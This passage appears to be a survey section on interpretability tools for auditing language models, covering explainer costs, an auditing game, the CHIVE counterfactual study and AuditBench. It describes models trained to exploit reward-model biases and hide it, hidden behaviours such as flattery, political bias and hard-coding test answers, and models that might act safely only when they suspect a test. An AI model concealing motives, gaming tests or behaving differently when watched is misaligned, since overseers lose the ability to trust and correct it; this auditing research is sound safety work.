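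On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a Llama decoder scored 0.379 and the Qwen decoder 0.369 for similarity to reference answers, where higher is better. The score was 0.346 when the decoder had been adapted to a different subject model and only the new adapter was trained for Llama. A larger Qwen decoder (14 billion parameters) scored 0.388. An outside model can apparently do about as well as the subject model if the translation between them gets enough training.

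This result covers only questions about short texts, such as a person's profession or the gist of a passage. The explainer can answer them by text inversion, which the first training stage teaches directly. The decoder did much worse on factual questions without the activations, so they did matter. But the paper did not test feature labels, so it is still unclear whether one explainer could label the features of many models.

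The saving is also partial, because every new subject model and layer needs its own adapter. But Pepper and colleagues found that one adapter trained on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better than 32 separate ones.

### Paying per feature or per model

An agent has to run new experiments for every feature, while a trained explainer has a large initial cost and then answers cheaply. Let F be the cost of labels and training, m the cost of each description afterwards, and a the agent's cost per feature. Training is then cheaper once the number of features exceeds

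F / (a − m).

Published figures put F at roughly $134 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Training an adapter took at most 15 hours on three A100 chips, or 45 GPU-hours. (Elsewhere, the paper gives a figure of about 10.) At the roughly $1.79 per GPU-hour that Choi and colleagues paid, training would cost about $81. Labeling the dataset's 61,521 features would add about $53, based on EleutherAI's estimate of $1,300 for 1.5 million labels.

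Writing six descriptions of 15 tokens each would take about half a GPU-second at the speed the paper implies, so m, the trained explainer's cost per feature, is about $0.0003. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent costs at most one cent per feature with GPT-4o-mini. At one cent, training would pay for itself after about 14,000 features. Assuming a stronger agent cost $1 per feature, training would pay for itself after about 134 features.

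This estimate leaves out the cost of testing. Pepper and colleagues spent about 59 GPU-hours measuring hit rates for the 70-billion-parameter model. Spread over five methods and 1,000 features, that is about two cents per feature, far more than it cost to write the descriptions. An explainer that tests its six candidates this way would cost more per feature than the cheap agent, so it would never recover the cost of training. The comparison is unfair to the explainer, though, because the agent's cost was for Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller and cheaper to run. Still, a trained explainer is clearly cheaper only if users accept most of its descriptions untested.

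An explainer that takes the direction as input also needs much less text. Choi and colleagues spent $21,125 in total, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Three-quarters of this went on writing the descriptions, mainly because each neuron required about 111,000 tokens of input. Human labour would still cost far more, since at the expert's 3.6 minutes per neuron, describing every neuron once would take about 27,500 hours.

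A trained explainer that reads vectors can also describe vectors that have no list of top examples, such as a single activation in the middle of a sentence. For example, when given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", the subject model answers "Athens" without mentioning Plato. On 500 questions of this kind, the adapter's descriptions named the unstated intermediate answer (here, Plato) 91% of the time, compared with 56% without training.

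This measure is generous because a single mention among about 6,400 descriptions per question counted as a success. On questions where both versions succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The explainer could also have recovered "The Republic" from the activation and supplied "Plato" from its own knowledge.

Agents can also change a feature and see what the model then writes, as DAFI does. The feature labels in these studies describe only what activates a feature, so a label that takes fewer resources to produce may also cover less of the feature's behavior.

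### The missing comparison with agents

There seems to be no published comparison of a trained explainer and a full experimental agent on the same features with the same scoring. Huang and colleagues compared their predictive concept decoder only with prompting, LatentQA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The comparison between an activation oracle and GPT-5 mini on SAE features comes a little closer, but GPT-5 mini served as an off-the-shelf labeller and did not design its own tests.

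Comparing results across papers doesn't settle the question either. Pepper and colleagues count any activation above zero, while *SAGE* counts only much stronger activations. The two papers also use different features and subject models, so SAGE's 72% on Gemma-2-2b and the adapter's 69.7% on Llama-3.3-70B don't show which method is better.

The trained explainers' best results also depend on testing several descriptions and choosing one, which is part of an agent's method. Choi and colleagues choose among 25 descriptions by simulation score, and Pepper and colleagues choose among six by testing them on new text. Agents also use failed tests to write better descriptions, which neither system does. Nobody has yet measured how much that step would improve a trained explainer's first attempt.

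## Do explanations of activations help to predict and audit behaviour?

Auditors want to know what a model will do and why, and even a true explanation of an activation may not help them find out. Two studies from 2026, with three researchers in common, tested whether such explanations help and got opposite results. In the May study, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped an agent find a model's hidden motive. In the August study, NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not help an agent predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt.

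### Searching for a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditing game from earlier Anthropic research. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The target was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 things all reward models supposedly prefer, such as recipes with chocolate and answers that don't send the user to a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so.

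An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated this model and wrote a report. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. This setup combines the two approaches to explanation, since the agent uses the trained explainer as a tool and decides where to apply it.

To win, the agent had to find the root cause, not just notice that the model put chocolate in every recipe. Its report had to show that the model knew of the preferences as documented reward-model biases, for example by naming the Oxford study.

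Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time and agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found explanations that referred to "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for single preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general.

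The NLA also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. It made no difference when the agent could search only the pretraining data, because the agent then often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the data did worse than agents limited to the pretraining data, apparently because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there.

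The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the model under audit. Both trained on generic text without the Oxford documents, but the NLA could have recovered only "chocolate" from an activation and added the rest from knowledge already in its weights. Its wins are therefore weaker evidence that the motive was in the activations. This may not matter to an auditor, who can also start from a copy and would learn the motive either way.

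One result suggests that the NLA got some of this information from the activations. NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned specific preferences but not reward models, and memory alone would not explain a difference between layers. However, the researchers chose the successful layer because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use.

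Most investigations with an NLA still failed. Ten independent runs would have about a 75% chance of at least one win at a win rate of 13%, compared with 26% at a rate of 3%, but someone would still have to recognise the right report among the ten. The NLA mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to a single cause, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

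*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour on related prompts, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. For example, if the explanation is that misleading parameter names caused a coding error, changing the names should prevent the error. Researchers can check this prediction without knowing the true cause.

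They needed many natural behaviours with experiments on their causes, so they built a pipeline called CHIVE:

1. **Sample.** The subject model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviours in the answers. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
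3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10–15 experiments. The subject model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the yes-or-no question.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function

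randomNum(max, min) = floor(random() × max) + min,

where random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers contained the error. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, so the names seem to be the main cause.

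Each experiment then becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters lowered the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The researchers left out changes between 15 and 50 points. With 30 answers per prompt, the standard error of a difference can be as high as 13 points, so many labels would have depended on chance if they had used a single cut-off at 30.

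They also removed claims if the cause was vague, the edit changed several things at once or the effect did not replicate. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

A second agent, the predictor, reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In some conditions, it can also make up to five tool calls. With an activation oracle, it chooses a passage and asks a question about it. With an NLA or SAE, it chooses up to 32 tokens per call. The NLA returns written explanations, and the SAE returns the labels of the 15 most active features at each token. All the tools are read-only, because a predictor that could edit the prompt or the activations could run something close to the experiment it is supposed to predict.

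The table gives each predictor's AUC for ranking true claims about Gemma above false ones (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also did not help on Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, or when the researchers put back the claims they had removed. Allowing two or ten tool calls instead of five did not help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

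### Explanations that rarely mention causes

The tools did change the predictor's answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its overall accuracy was about 73% without the NLA and about 72% with it.

Some explanations helped the predictor. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor had to judge the claim that adding a requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. None of the NLA's explanations mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor concluded that the added requirement would not help. It lowered its probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

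In another case, the explanations misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing the default stopped the behaviour. From the transcript alone, the predictor gave a probability of 0.56 to the claim that the default caused the lookup. The NLA's explanations were about famous streamers, which made the default seem irrelevant, and the probability fell to 0.32.

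To be really useful here, an explanation would have to connect a feature of the prompt with the behaviour. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both, but stated a causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Explaining every token of the transcript raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

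One possible reason is that an activation contains what the model computed on one prompt, while the model's behaviour on a different prompt also depends on how later layers use that information. For example, the activation at "max" might represent an upper limit without showing whether the idea of a limit will outweigh the arithmetic. Bazzani and Mossing also suspect that activations contain little information about counterfactuals, since neither better NLAs nor longer training improved scores on their test with misleading hints. The information could also be present in a form that current tools miss, and neither study can distinguish between these possibilities.

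Another suggestion, from a reader's comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, is that many of the behaviours may simply follow patterns in the training data, with little internal processing to detect. For example, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. In its written reasoning, the model gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when it was moved to the end, the model picked it 4 times instead of 30 out of 30. The reader suggests that lists of shows in the training data may usually start with the best one.

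Supporters often recommend NLAs for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested how easily a model could guess the causes in four published NLA case studies. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which predate the NLA paper, a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the English prompts that got replies in Russian, Opus 4.1 guessed the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. The researchers who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. The hidden motive seems to have been much harder to guess, since agents without an NLA or training data hardly ever found it.

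### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model reads one of its own conversations, followed by a claim, and answers yes or no. Opus 4.6 investigated the smaller model, but the larger one investigated itself, so its improvement did not depend on a stronger investigator.

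On claims from new investigations, both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on a task they were not trained on, in which the model had to predict whether its answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The hint was, for example, the user's opinion on a moral question or a professor's answer to an exam question. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and incorrect "yes" answers.

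| Subject model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the smaller model nearly always answered "yes" and the larger one usually answered "no". The smaller model became better than Opus at predicting when it would give in to a user's opinion, but Opus still did better in the other three rows.

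The models did not seem to learn to predict their own behaviour by inspecting themselves. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. These results support Transluce's argument that behaviour with checkable outcomes can be used to train good predictors. Text was enough to train these predictors, so the results don't support the idea that a predictor needs access to activations.

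Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict the claims but made strong models less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

### Traces of narrow training

The target in the auditing game had a behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into it, whereas CHIVE studies behaviours that arose naturally. This matters because training on a narrow topic can leave obvious traces, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a model before and after such training on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the topic. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated the average difference

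δⱼ = average of (activation after training − activation before training).

Researchers applied the Activation Difference Lens to a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes. When they converted the model's average activation difference into words, they got terms such as "culinary". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cakes. In Blasi Núñez and colleagues' tests on harmful advice, this method did better than activation oracles and NLAs.

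An agent based on GPT-5 received such results for 33 trained models and could send each model up to five prompts. It identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces look like a form of overfitting. If all the training texts are about cakes, a constant push towards cakes improves the model's predictions on them. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5, although some models learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few traces or none.

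Traces like these make auditing easier because the explainer can pick up a concept with no obvious reason to be there. Reward models have nothing to do with a recipe, so an explanation that mentions them stands out. In CHIVE, however, the causes are ordinary parts of the prompt, such as the word "max", so an explanation that mentions them adds little to what the predictor can already read.

How well an auditing tool works can depend on how a model was trained, even when the resulting behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation is about the military. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles and three other tools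 still varied greatly between training methods.

The quirk was often harder to find when researchers had built it into the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards, and usually much harder to find when the model had learned it from another model's answers. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in larger ones. But a tool that wins an auditing game may succeed partly because of how researchers implanted the behaviour.

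### What tools add to an investigating agent

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the behaviour.

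With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using activations. They had another model write many varied prompts for techniques such as making the target continue a text outside the chat format. The same techniques did not help when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

The effect of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. With the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. On models that the researchers had also explicitly penalised for confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

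A single impressive case can be misleading. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the improved prompting tools each succeeded in 15 runs, so discovering the bias did not require activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent never used the basic text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE's labels mentioned the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked only general coding questions and missed the cheating.

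Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak investigator, and a stronger agent might use the tools better. But the predictors in CHIVE were much stronger and still did not benefit. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites CHIVE when it concludes that current tools such as activation oracles give interpretability agents no clear gains. AuditBench and the auditing game suggest that this conclusion is too broad, since activation tools did help with some trained models. However, AuditBench also suggests that better prompting often helps more.

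### Questions that prompt edits cannot answer

The read-only rule also limits what CHIVE can show about interpretability agents, because these agents get most of their evidence from experiments. Only the investigator may run experiments, and the results of those experiments determine the correct answers. The study therefore tests whether reading activations can replace an experiment, not whether it can help an agent choose a better one. A useful follow-up would give the investigator an NLA and measure whether it finds causes with fewer experiments.

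People can check whether renaming a parameter fixes an error by renaming it, so they don't need an explainer for that. A full investigation costs only about $2 in model fees. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and present their test as a proxy for questions that are harder to check.

Samuel Marks, a co-author, argues in a comment on the forum version that interpretability has most to offer on those harder questions. For instance, a model might refrain from seriously harming someone only because it suspects a test. Researchers could check this by making the test more realistic, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model could kill someone. Or a model might knowingly give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. Marks considers CHIVE a fair test and became less confident in the tools because of it, but he doesn't think it covers the questions where they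 could help most.

Developers already use NLAs for questions like these. For example, Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. This finding is about what the model represents, so CHIVE does not contradict it.

People usually care about an explainer's findings because of what they imply about behaviour. For example, an NLA's explanation might suggest that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise, which is the kind of claim that CHIVE tests. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive, and ideally testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note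 that most case studies in developers' safety reports do not compare the tool's findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so it is hard to know how much the explainer added.
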